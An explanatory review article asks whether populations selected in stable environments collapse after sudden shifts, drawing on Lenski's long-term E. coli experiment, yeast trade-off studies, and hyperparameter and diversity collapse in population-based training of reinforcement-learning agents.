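# Do populations of agents selected in stable environments collapse under sudden shifts?

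## What the question means and how it can be tested

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in heritable traits that affect how many offspring they leave. Traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations, but which traits help depends on the surroundings. A thick coat that helps an animal in the cold is a burden in the heat, and a population that always lives in the cold is never exposed to that disadvantage. Evolutionary biologists ask whether such populations fail when conditions change. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence, where researchers often train software agents in simulated worlds that stay the same throughout training and then use them elsewhere.

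Here, a stable environment is one whose demands stay the same throughout selection. A shift is a change that is fast relative to how quickly the population can adapt. A year-long change is sudden for elephants but gradual for laboratory bacteria, which can go through about 2,000 generations in that time.

### Fitness, specialists and generalists

Biologists use "fitness" to mean reproductive success in several senses, two of which matter here. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) define absolute fitness as the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to produce over one complete life cycle. An asexual population grows if its average absolute fitness is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Relative fitness compares one type with another and determines only their shares of the population. According to Fink and Manhart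 (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, absolute fitness is relevant to extinction and to evolutionary rescue, in which a population headed for extinction adapts fast enough to survive, while relative fitness is relevant to whether a new mutation will take over. A type can have the highest relative fitness in a population that is dying out, so knowing which type won does not show whether the population grew or shrank.

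A specialist does well in one environment and poorly in others, while a generalist does acceptably across many. The usual explanation for specialists is a trade-off in which traits that improve performance in one environment reduce it in others. Visher and Boots (2020) reviewed the evidence, mainly from viruses, in *The problem of mediocre generalists* and found that such trade-offs are real but far from universal. Correlations between a virus's fitness on one host and its fitness on another range from negative to positive. A population can therefore adapt to a single environment without becoming a specialist, so researchers need to measure whether it has specialized.

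Some researchers also use the labels more loosely. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* classifies a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* as a generalist if its relative growth rate rose at both 15 and 43 °C, and as a specialist if it rose at only one. A specialist in that sense may still grow as well as it did before at the other temperature.

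### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as a loop. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

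In reinforcement learning, reward plays roughly the role that reproductive success plays in biology. The parallel is loose because most reinforcement learning algorithms change one agent's policy directly, without births or deaths. Population-based training is closer to natural selection because it replaces the worst of many agents with altered copies of the best. Neither approach favors an ability that never affects reward during training.

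Most learning algorithms assume a stationary environment, which Maisonhaute and colleagues define as one where the rules that determine the next state and the reward stay constant over time. This assumption is harder to meet in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several learning agents share an environment and what each gains from an action depends on what the others do. For any one agent, its opponents and partners are part of the environment. That environment is stable if their behavior never changes, and it shifts when unfamiliar partners replace them, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

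### Three meanings of collapse

"Collapse" can mean an immediate loss of performance, extinction, or a failure to recover through further evolution or training. These outcomes do not always occur together, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and a study that reports "collapse" is hard to use unless it says which kind it means. For example, a population may lose most of its members within a few generations and later regain its numbers, while trained agents may lose only a little reward at first and then fail to learn what the new conditions require.

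Many models and experiments cannot test for extinction because they exclude it by design. Smith and colleagues point out that models built on relative fitness set the population size from outside, so the population never shrinks however low its fitness falls. One example is the model in *Evolution in a changing environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013), which contains specialists, generalists and maladapted individuals. Each birth removes one randomly chosen individual, so the population size stays fixed. Specialists can dominate when the environment changes slowly, and generalists dominate when it changes fast and harmful mutations are rare. The fixed size is not a problem for Baronchelli and colleagues, who study only the proportions of each type, but it prevents the model from showing a population dying out.

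Most AI experiments can measure how much performance agents lose and whether they recover, but can't show whether a population would go extinct, because the experimenter sets the number of agents. Population-based training replaces each removed agent with a copy of another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) defines a team as a fixed set of N agents, so even if every agent fails at a new task, there are still N in the next round. Extinction can occur only if the experimenter builds it in, for instance by letting agents die without replacement.

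### A worked example

Suppose that a specialist type multiplies by 1.2 each generation in environment A and by 0.5 in environment B, while a generalist type multiplies by 1.05 in both. In constant A, the ratio of specialists to generalists grows by a factor of 1.2/1.05, or about 1.143, every generation. If the specialists start as 1 individual in 1,000, they equal the generalists in number after ln 999 / ln 1.143, or about 52, generations. After 100 generations, only about 1 individual in 630 is a generalist. The generalists' share falls even though their numbers still grow by 5% a generation.

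Now suppose B permanently replaces A at generation 100, when the population is one million. Performance drops severely, with the average growth factor falling at once from 1.2 to 0.5. The number of specialists halves every generation, while the remaining 1,600 or so generalists keep growing and outnumber them by the ninth generation after the shift. The total population reaches its low of about 3,100 in the twelfth generation. It does not go extinct, but it recovers slowly, taking about 132 generations from the shift to return to one million.

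The outcome depends on more than the growth factors. With 1,000 individuals at the time of the shift, the same arithmetic gives one or two generalists and a low point of about three individuals, few enough to die out by chance. With no generalists, even a million specialists would dwindle to less than one individual in 20 generations. If an experimenter had held the population at one million throughout, the generalists would still have overtaken the specialists in the ninth generation, but the data would not have shown the near-extinction.

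What if the environment alternates instead of changing once? Growth factors multiply from one generation to the next, so the average that matters over the long run is the geometric mean. One generation in A and one in B multiply the specialists by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is √0.6, or about 0.77, per generation. The specialists shrink and lose to the generalists at 1.05. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, give the general rule: raise each growth factor to the power of the probability of its environment, multiply the results, and the type with the highest product will eventually dominate. If A fills a fraction p of generations, the specialist wins in the long run only if

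p × ln 1.2 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > ln 1.05,

which requires p to be above about 0.85. Each generation in B sets the specialists back, relative to the generalists, by as much as 5.6 generations in A put them ahead. The ordinary arithmetic mean gives a different and wrong answer. With A in 80% of generations, the specialist's arithmetic mean is 1.06, slightly better than the generalist's 1.05, but its geometric mean is only about 1.007 and it loses.

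This calculation assumes that neither type can go extinct or mutate. The rule also assumes a large population, generations that do not overlap, and growth that crowding never slows. It leaves out how quickly the environment switches, which can matter a lot in real populations.

When populations can go extinct, the geometric mean of their growth rates does not by itself give their chance of surviving for a particular length of time. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and could contain only whole numbers of them. In one set of runs, they held the geometric mean at 0.95 and varied how much growth rates fluctuated. All such populations eventually die out because the mean is below 1, but a larger share survived 100 generations when growth rates fluctuated more.

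Mutation can reverse the ranking. McEnany and Good (2026), in *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, modeled large populations in which many beneficial mutations compete at once. A mutation with a strong trade-off could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist mutation with the same geometric mean. This is because a lineage that does well for a while produces further beneficial mutations sooner and keeps them after conditions turn against it. The example above therefore works well for two unchanging types in a large population but is a poor way to predict what happens in bacteria that are evolving quickly.

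### What a fair test needs

To show that selection in a stable environment makes populations fragile, an experiment has to rule out several other explanations. The first step is to compare the evolved population with its ancestor. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) gives an example from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, in which 12 populations of *E. coli* have grown on glucose for more than 50,000 generations. After the first 2,000 generations, tests of one evolved clone's respiration showed 171 relative gains and only 32 losses. Even the losses did not make the clone less fit than its ancestor, only worse on those foods than on glucose. Without the ancestor for comparison, that gap could be mistaken for damage.

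The standard way to compare evolved bacteria with their ancestor is to grow both in the same flask. Fink and Manhart note that fitness per generation, the measure used in Lenski's experiment, is undefined if the ancestor fails to grow. This is a problem for research on sudden shifts, but fitness per growth cycle still works in that case. For trained agents, the literal ancestor is often a policy that acts at random, and nearly any training will improve on it. A saved copy from earlier in training is a more demanding baseline.

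A fair test also needs a control group with a history of variation. Without one, if populations from a stable environment do badly after the shift, the cause might be the harshness of the new conditions rather than the earlier stability. *Adaptation to pH stress by Vibrio fischeri can affect its symbiosis* describes an experiment with both this kind of control and an ancestor for comparison. Bacteria evolved for 2,000 generations in acid conditions, in alkaline conditions, or in a regime that combined the two, and each group then competed against its ancestor.

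The control group must have equal time or, for trained agents, equal compute. Some ambiguity remains even then, because a population that divides its time between two environments may adapt more slowly to each. *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes* raises this problem for yeast populations that evolved under constant or fluctuating stress and were all measured in the same two conditions, with no stress and with 80% stress. If adaptation proceeds equally fast everywhere, populations from fluctuating conditions that fall below the line joining the two constant groups have traded performance for breadth, but otherwise they may only need more time.

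Every group must then face the same shift, and preferably more than one, because a population that survives one kind of change may not survive another. In the 82,620 experiments that Li and colleagues ran on teams of agents, policies that coped with noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. Visher and Boots also warn that simple laboratory conditions with plentiful resources can hide the costs of adaptation.

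The drop in performance and the recovery need separate measures. Robustness means keeping performance through a change, and resilience means regaining it afterwards. Li and colleagues measure robustness as the expected total reward while a disturbance is in force. To measure resilience, they start the agents in the disturbed state, remove the disturbance, and measure the reward from there. They found policies that had either quality without the other. The policies were fixed during these tests, however, so agents could recover only by using what they had already learned. Testing whether agents can recover by learning something new requires further training after the shift.

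Few studies meet all of these conditions. Lenski's experiment has the ancestor and a very large number of generations, but all 12 populations live under the same regime, so it has no control group from a varied environment.

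## How unused abilities decay under constant selection

A bacterium that lives on glucose for thousands of generations gains nothing from being able to digest other foods, so selection does not remove mutations that damage that ability. The bacterium becomes a specialist by losing such abilities, as *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* points out. Biologists explain these losses mainly by antagonistic pleiotropy and mutation accumulation, which differ in how soon they would leave a population vulnerable to a shift.

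### Two ways to lose an ability

Antagonistic pleiotropy occurs when a mutation that helps in the current environment does harm in another. For example, a bacterium living on glucose might lose the genes for using another sugar, ribose. If cells without those genes grow slightly faster on glucose, their descendants take over, and the whole population can no longer live on ribose.

In mutation accumulation, a mutation that would be harmful in another environment has no effect in the current one, so it spreads or disappears by chance. In a population of N bacteria that each acquire neutral mutations at a rate of u per generation, N × u new mutations appear every generation. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, because one cell's descendants will in time replace all the others and every cell is equally likely to be that one. The expected number that take over is therefore N × u ×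 1/N = u per generation, regardless of population size.

A harmless mutation can also spread quickly if it is in the same cell as a beneficial one. Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. It is especially common in bacteria that do not exchange genes, because each cell passes on its whole genome together.

Beneficial mutations take over fastest when a population is new to its environment, so losses from antagonistic pleiotropy should mostly come early. The same losses should also appear in populations that adapt separately to the same conditions, because similar beneficial mutations tend to succeed in each. Losses from mutation accumulation should build up slowly and steadily, affect different abilities in different populations, and come faster where the mutation rate is higher.

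These signs can be misleading. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, note that separate populations may adapt through different mutations with different side effects, and that one mutation's side effects can depend on the others in the same genome. Either would make losses from antagonistic pleiotropy look scattered. These losses could also come late, since the most beneficial mutations don't necessarily have the worst side effects. Conversely, losses from mutation accumulation can come early through hitchhiking, because slightly harmful mutations have more chances to spread with beneficial ones during early, rapid adaptation. The effect of the mutation rate is less ambiguous, and it became the main test in Lenski's experiment.

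### The Lenski experiment

Lenski founded his 12 populations in 1988 from a single strain of *E. coli*. Each lives at 37 °C in a shaken flask holding 10 ml of liquid, in which glucose is the only food the ancestor could use. Every day, a researcher transfers 1% of each culture to a fresh flask. Each population then grows 100-fold, from roughly 5 million to 500 million cells, which takes about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100).

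The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them to compare descendants directly with their ancestors. The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and returned to Michigan in 2025 (Michigan State University, *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU*, 2025). By November 2025 the frozen record had reached 82,500 generations (Barrick, *Return of the coli*, 2025).

The environment is stable in that the same cycle repeats every day, but conditions change within each day. The bacteria use up the glucose in a few hours and then wait for the next transfer. Even the wait can involve trade-offs. Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) found trade-offs in yeast between the earlier and later parts of the period after food runs out (*Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*).

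Competitive fitness on glucose rose by about 70% over the first 20,000 generations. Most of the gain came early, and fitness rose only about a tenth as fast between generations 15,000 and 20,000 as in the first 5,000. Several populations also acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about 100-fold. These "mutator" populations should lose unused abilities much faster than the rest if mutation accumulation is the main cause of the decay, but not if antagonistic pleiotropy is.

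One mutator population recently provided a clear case of hitchhiking. It kept the ability to use arabinose, a sugar the flasks never contain, for some 80,000 generations and then lost it in fewer than 1,000. Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers in Texas, reported on the experiment's website that one colony among about a hundred lacked the ability at generation 80,000. About half the colonies lacked it at generation 80,500, as did all 54 on a plate 267 generations later. Sequencing showed that a neutral mutation had disabled a gene for using arabinose. Such a mutation could hardly have spread that fast unless the same cells carried a beneficial one.

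### Early evidence for trade-offs

*Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000), a doctoral dissertation, was the first broad survey of lost abilities. Cooper used commercial plates with 95 wells, each holding a different food and a dye that changes color when bacteria break down food for energy. After 10,000 generations, total activity across the foods was on average 15% below the ancestor's. Complete losses were rare, and ribose was the only food that all 12 populations had almost entirely stopped using.

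Cooper also followed the losses over time and published the results with Lenski in *Nature* in 2000. They compared the populations as a group with the ancestor on 64 foods, using a strict statistical threshold to account for the many comparisons. After only 2,000 generations, before any population had become a mutator, most populations shared a decline on nine foods. The number was 16 after 10,000 generations and had not changed by 20,000. Antagonistic pleiotropy predicted such early, parallel losses.

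The mutators seemed to confirm this. Cooper estimated that a population with the normal mutation rate would acquire about 25 mutations by chance in 10,000 generations, of which only about one would alter a function the plates could measure. For the three populations that had become mutators by then, the estimates of such function-altering mutations were 76, 70 and 15. Yet these populations had not lost significantly more function than the others after either 10,000 or 20,000 generations. Cooper and Lenski concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the main cause of the losses.

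The loss of the ability to use ribose fits that conclusion, though more than one process contributed to it. A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes causes deletions there at an unusually high rate, so cells without the genes kept appearing in every population. Cooper found that the deletion gave bacteria a small advantage on glucose, and that it probably also spread alongside more beneficial mutations in the same cells. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* notes that the same deletion has appeared repeatedly in other experiments on glucose.

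Despite the declines on the plates, the bacteria could still outcompete their ancestor in some unfamiliar environments. When Cooper grew bacteria from generation 10,000 in the same flask as the ancestor, all 12 populations did better than the ancestor with a tenth of the usual glucose and with ten times the usual amount. Nine also did better in a diluted rich broth containing almost no glucose, and the other three were about equal to the ancestor. By generation 20,000, some populations did worse than the ancestor in the broth.

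### The re-test by growth rate

Leiby and Marx repeated the respiration test on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000 and again found that respiration had declined on nearly every food. But it had declined even on glucose, on which the populations had plainly improved. The test also showed no difference in respiration on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, between the one population that had evolved to eat it and the populations that could not.

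Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in shaken plates with nearly the same medium as in the experiment. Growth and respiration often disagreed. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired without growing, and in 11 they grew without measurable respiration. Where both occurred, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. The most likely explanation is that the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the color of the dye, regardless of the food. A single such change would look like a parallel loss on dozens of foods, the pattern Cooper and Lenski had taken as evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy.

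The growth rates gave a different result. At generation 20,000, the evolved strains grew faster than the ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food and slower in 99. At generation 50,000, they grew faster in 119 and slower in 167. The large number of gains is especially surprising because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration test had shown widespread losses.

Differences in mutation rate explain most of the reversal. The table groups the strains by mutation rate and gives the number of combinations in which each group grew faster or slower than the ancestor.

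| Generation | Mutation rate | Faster | Slower | Share slower |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | Raised | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | Raised | 39 | 115 | 75% |

More populations became mutators between the two dates, so the membership of the groups changed. Even so, after 50,000 generations on glucose, strains with normal mutation rates had improved more often than they had declined. Five of the seven mutator strains had declined on essentially every alternative food, except for a few foods that one strain had come under selection to use. Of the other two, one had become a mutator late, and the other fed on material released by dead cells.

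A further test suggests that the mutators' abilities decayed partly because their proteins became less stable. Random changes to a protein often have this effect, and unstable proteins tend to work better at lower temperatures, so Leiby and Marx compared growth at 30 °C and at the usual 37 °C. Relative to the ancestor, the mutators from generation 50,000 did better at 30 °C in 98 cases and worse in 37, while the other strains were evenly split. In 61 cases mutators had lost all growth at 37 °C, but in 35 of these they grew at 30 °C, so many of the lost abilities were damaged but not gone.

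Many unused abilities survived or improved partly because the bacteria must build all their parts from glucose, which keeps much of their metabolism in use. But that protection is uneven. Maddamsetti (2022), in *Idiosyncratic Purifying Selection on Metabolic Enzymes in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, looked for signs that selection was removing harmful mutations from metabolic genes over 62,750 generations and found that the pattern differed between populations.

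The flasks also contain more than glucose, because the bacteria release acetate as they grow and other compounds when they die. The strongest and most widespread improvement by generation 20,000 was on acetate. Beneficial mutations can also have helpful side effects, even in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. In *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, descendants of two generalist programs evolved where only one logic operation, EQU, earned a reward. They lost most other operations but always kept OR, and often got better at it as they improved at EQU.

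It is hard to predict which abilities will decay. Leiby and Marx expected the bacteria to do worse on foods processed very differently from glucose, but they found no such relationship using a computer model of *E. coli* metabolism. Growth also did not fall further on foods that depend on more genes not needed for glucose, even though harmful mutations are more likely to hit a larger set of genes.

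The re-test weakened the case for antagonistic pleiotropy but did not eliminate it. All 12 populations lost the ability to grow on ribose early, and growth on another sugar, maltose, also tended to decline. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, measured growth directly instead of relying on the dye, and found that the populations had become worse at growing at extreme temperatures. Most of this decline came in the first 2,000 generations, and mutators did not decline more than the rest. In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepted that mutation accumulation had turned the mutators into specialists, but still considered antagonistic pleiotropy the best explanation for the early losses. Leiby and Marx note that the only sure way to decide between the two explanations is to put individual mutations into the ancestor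 and measure the effects of each.

### A hidden dependence on citrate

Populations can also come to rely on a constant part of their environment, so that they do worse without it even on their usual food. The medium in Lenski's experiment contains about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. Citrate binds iron and helps keep it available to cells. The ancestor grew about equally fast on glucose with or without citrate.

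In *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found that three populations had come to depend on citrate to grow well on glucose by generation 50,000. A strain from one of them grew 3.75 times as fast on glucose with citrate as without it. In another, citrate raised the final cell density by 80%. None of the three is the population that evolved to eat citrate after about 31,000 generations.

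Leiby and colleagues ruled out other explanations. Citric acid without sodium worked as well as the citrate salt, so sodium did not cause the effect. The bacteria could not grow on citrate alone, and when the researchers supplied glucose made with a heavier form of carbon, no detectable carbon from citrate ended up in the cells, so the bacteria were not eating it. Adding iron in a form that *E. coli* can absorb without citrate fully restored growth in one strain and restored about 90% of it in another. In the third strain, which had the 3.75-fold difference, iron raised the growth rate only about 13% as much as citrate did, so that strain probably has other defects.

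The most plausible explanation is that the bacteria lost some of their own means of collecting iron, which they hardly needed with so much citrate around. All three populations are mutators, which fits mutation accumulation. But half of the 12 populations had become mutators by then, so three chosen at random would all be mutators about 10% of the time. Leiby and colleagues left the cause open.

Selection can produce a similar dependence much faster. In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) grew *E. coli* in media containing amino acids that the bacteria can normally make. In under 2,000 generations, almost all the populations evolved strains that could no longer make them. D'Souza and Kost concluded that selection strongly favored losing the ability when the environment supplied the product.

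This kind of dependence is easy to miss. The usual medium contains citrate, so researchers who tested the citrate-dependent strains only on other sugars in that medium would not have seen the weakness. Removing the citrate reduces growth even though the main food, the temperature and the daily routine stay the same.

### Trade-offs across many environments

A single experiment on glucose can't show how common trade-offs are. In *The loci of environmental adaptation in a model eukaryote*, Chen and Zhang (2024) evolved 12 yeast populations in each of 252 constant environments for 800 generations. The environments differed in nutrients, toxins and drug-like chemicals. The researchers then sequenced the evolved yeast and looked for genes that had mutated more often than expected by chance.

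They then did what Leiby and Marx had recommended for *E. coli*. They chose one mutation from each of eight frequently mutated genes and put each mutation alone into the original strain. They tested each mutant's growth in up to ten "home" environments, where mutations in that gene had helped yeast adapt, and up to ten "foreign" environments, where the gene had not mutated. The mutations were beneficial in 66 of 76 home tests and harmful in 62 of 80 foreign ones. Since each strain differed from the original by a single introduced mutation, these results are direct evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy.

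For example, yeast repeatedly adapted by disabling the gene *IRA2*, which Chen and Zhang identified as contributing to adaptation in 104 of the 252 environments. Disabling it in the original strain increased growth in all ten home environments tested. It significantly reduced growth in eight of the foreign environments and had no significant effect in the other two.

These figures probably overstate how often a mutation would be harmful after a random shift. Chen and Zhang picked foreign environments in which the gene had not mutated, and a mutation is more likely to be harmful where selection has not favored it. A yeast population adapted to one of the 104 *IRA2* environments might well keep its advantage in another. Chen and Zhang also tested single mutations rather than evolved populations, which carry a median of seven mutations whose effects may partly cancel out.

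The yeast also had a different starting point from Lenski's bacteria. Chen and Zhang first let it adapt for 600 generations to the basic laboratory medium used in most of the environments. That probably used up many of the mutations that help under laboratory conditions in general, so more of the remaining ones helped only in particular environments. Lenski's ancestral strain was new to his daily routine, so many of its early improvements may have helped whatever the food. Visher and Boots describe yeast experiments that support this idea. Poorly adapted strains could improve at several metabolic tasks at once, but strains close to the limit of what was possible could improve at one only by getting worse at another.

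*Simultaneous optimization of lignocellulosic sugar catabolism via systematic laboratory evolution* also reports trade-offs in functions not under selection, in a recent experiment on another bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*. Strains that evolved on a single sugar grew up to 1.5 times as fast on xylose and 4.1 times as fast on arabinose. Strains that evolved on glucose did not improve significantly even on glucose.

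### How specialized the populations became

After fifty thousand generations in a stable environment, most of the mutator strains had become specialists, but the strains with normal mutation rates had not. The normal strains had lost particular abilities, such as using ribose, but still grew faster than the ancestor in 61% of the combinations tested. Broad decay in that time therefore required a raised mutation rate as well as constant selection on glucose, and a raised mutation rate can itself evolve in a constant environment.

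Slower growth on another sugar is an immediate loss of performance, but it is far from extinction. Under Lenski's routine, a population keeps its numbers if it can multiply 100-fold, or double about 6.64 times, in the 24 hours between transfers. Its doubling time must therefore average no more than about 3.6 hours, including any delay before growth begins. A strain that normally doubles every hour could grow half as fast on a new food and still persist indefinitely, as long as no faster competitor is present.

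Complete losses of an ability are more dangerous than partial ones. At generation 50,000, Leiby and Marx found 61 cases in which a mutator strain could not grow on a particular food at 37 °C, and 23 such cases among the other strains. If a population were suddenly left with only a food it could not grow on, the daily transfers would dilute the population away unless it regained the ability in time.

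Some losses would matter immediately after a sudden shift. The ancestor was partly resistant to the antibiotic novobiocin. When Cooper spread about 250 of its cells on plates containing the drug, about 40 colonies grew. After 10,000 generations without the drug, the bacteria tested from nine of the 12 populations produced no colonies.

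## How selection uses up diversity in a training population

The bacteria in Lenski's experiment lost abilities they didn't need in their environment. Selection also removes differences between individuals, because the descendants of a few successful ones replace the rest. Standing variation, meaning heritable differences already present when conditions change, may include traits that work in the new conditions, so a population that has lost it could struggle to adapt. This loss is easy to study in population-based training (PBT), because the selection rule is simple and researchers can record every copy it makes.

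### How population-based training works

A neural network has weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers normally choose beforehand. One important hyperparameter is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Good values are hard to guess, and the best value often changes as training goes on. PBT searches for them while it trains many agents at once:

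1. Create a population of agents with random weights and randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Train each agent separately for a fixed number of steps.
3. Measure each agent's average reward and rank the agents.
4. Overwrite the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter, including both weights and hyperparameters.
5. Change the copies' hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each one by either 0.8 or 1.25 at random.
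6. Go back to step 2.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population based training. In one version, copies of agents in the top fifth of the population replace agents in the bottom fifth. Unlike a newborn animal, a copy inherits everything its parent has learned. On 15 levels of a 3D game environment, the method raised the average final score to 106% of human performance, from 93% for the same number of agents trained without copying. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181%.

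### How copying leaves one lineage

Suppose there are eight agents, A to H, ranked from best to worst, and every copy performs exactly as well as its parent. In each round, copies of the top quarter (two agents) replace the bottom quarter.

| Round | Population, best to worst | Original lineages left |
|---|---|---:|
| Start | A B C D E F G H | 8 |
| 1 | A A B B C D E F | 6 |
| 2 | A A A A B B C D | 4 |
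| 3 | A A A A A A B B | 2 |
| 4 | A A A A A A A A | 1 |

After four rounds, every agent descends from A. A population of 32 takes only six rounds under the same rule.

This example is extreme because the ranking never changes, but lineages disappear even if the ranking is pure luck. Suppose 32 agents are equally good, their order is random in every round, and each of the top eight is copied once. Each round then produces eight parent-copy pairs out of 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 possible pairs, so the chance that two randomly chosen agents come from the same agent in the previous round is 8/496, or 1 in 62. The chance that they trace back to different original agents after t rounds is (61/62)ᵗ, which is about 44% after 50 rounds and less than one in ten million after 1,000.

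Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for populations trained on Atari games and on generating images, and found that each population's final agents all descended from a single initial agent. They pointed out that the number of original lineages can only fall, because copying never creates a new one. Some rival branches survived for a long time before dying out.

The final agents still differ, because each copy changes as it trains separately. But they all start from the same solution and may never leave it if every route to a better one temporarily lowers their reward. In the Atari experiments, populations of ten or fewer agents often gave poorer results. Jaderberg and colleagues attributed this to PBT greedily favoring immediate gains, which leaves it stuck when there is too little diversity. They found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent improvements.

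### When selection does worse than no selection

In longer training runs, 32 agents could get stuck too. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) compared PBT with random search, which gives each agent random hyperparameters at the start and then never copies or replaces anything, so it is in effect PBT without selection. Both methods trained 32 agents to move simulated robots in five tasks. PBT ranked its agents every million steps and adjusted two hyperparameters, the learning rate and one that encourages exploration.

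Each method ran seven times with different random seeds, and its score was its best agent's score. The table shows the interquartile mean, which averages roughly the middle half of the runs. The last column shows a variant of PBT described below.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps | Multi-frequency PBT, 1 billion steps |
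|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

At 50 million steps, PBT was clearly ahead of random search on Walker2D and clearly behind it only on Humanoid. By one billion steps, PBT trailed on four of the five tasks, by 7% to 13% on three and by 45% on Walker2D. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score.

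Hopper was the only task where PBT finished level with random search, although neither method improved much there after 50 million steps. Performance also dropped sharply in a substantial number of PBT runs on Hopper and Humanoid, which the average doesn't show.

### Hyperparameter collapse and diversity collapse

Doulazmi and colleagues blame two processes, which they call hyperparameter collapse and diversity collapse. Both terms refer to a loss of variety within the population. Either process might contribute to an immediate loss of performance, extinction or a failure to recover, but the terms don't refer to those outcomes.

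Hyperparameter collapse happens because lowering the learning rate usually improves performance right away. The agent stops making large changes and fine-tunes what it already does. Agents with higher learning rates might eventually find something better, but they rank lower in the meantime and PBT overwrites them. The copies that replace them have low learning rates, and the lowest of these tend to win the next round. A lineage that drew the factor 0.8 each time would fall from the top of the initial range to the bottom, a 100-fold drop, in 21 copies, which could take as little as 21 million steps with a ranking every million. One PBT population on Humanoid collapsed this way and stopped improving after 340 million steps. Humanoid has tempting but limited solutions, such as running on one leg, that agents can leave only by performing much worse for a time.

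Copying itself causes diversity to collapse. As the descendants of a few agents take over, the population ends up searching near one solution, even if its learning rates are still high enough to explore.

To separate diversity collapse from hyperparameter collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every agent's hyperparameters at the same standard values. PBT could then copy only weights, which ruled out hyperparameter collapse. They compared it with 32 agents trained independently with the same settings. PBT still fell behind in some cases, so copying alone can do harm. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying alone beat independent training, and PBT did worse only when it could also change hyperparameters. PBT's poor result on Walker2D is therefore mainly evidence of hyperparameter collapse. The evidence for diversity collapse is also indirect, because they inferred it from scores and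 did not measure how different the agents were.

PBT's results depend heavily on how often it selects. Doulazmi and colleagues ran separate PBT populations that ranked their agents every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Most of the populations that selected less often beat random search, so some selection was better than none. The best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. A population that selects every 50 million steps has only 20 rounds in a billion steps. By the calculation above, if rankings were random, two of its agents would still descend from different original agents 72% of the time.

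The multi-frequency variant divides the 32 agents into four groups of eight, one for each of these intervals, and lets agents move between groups. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its hyperparameters. A slower group copies only the weights from a faster one, so the low learning rates that win in the short term do not spread to it. This variant had the highest score on all five tasks at both 50 million and one billion steps. Versions that copied hyperparameters in both directions, or had no movement between groups, did worse.

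Simpler remedies helped less. Increasing the population to 80 greatly improved PBT on Hopper but was not enough on Walker2D. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 agents than with 32, perhaps because a larger population finds an attractive but limited solution sooner. Another method stored the 16 best agents seen so far and returned them to the population every 50 rounds. This fixed the sudden drops on Hopper, but on Humanoid the stored agents soon all shared the same limited solution, so keeping them did not preserve diversity.

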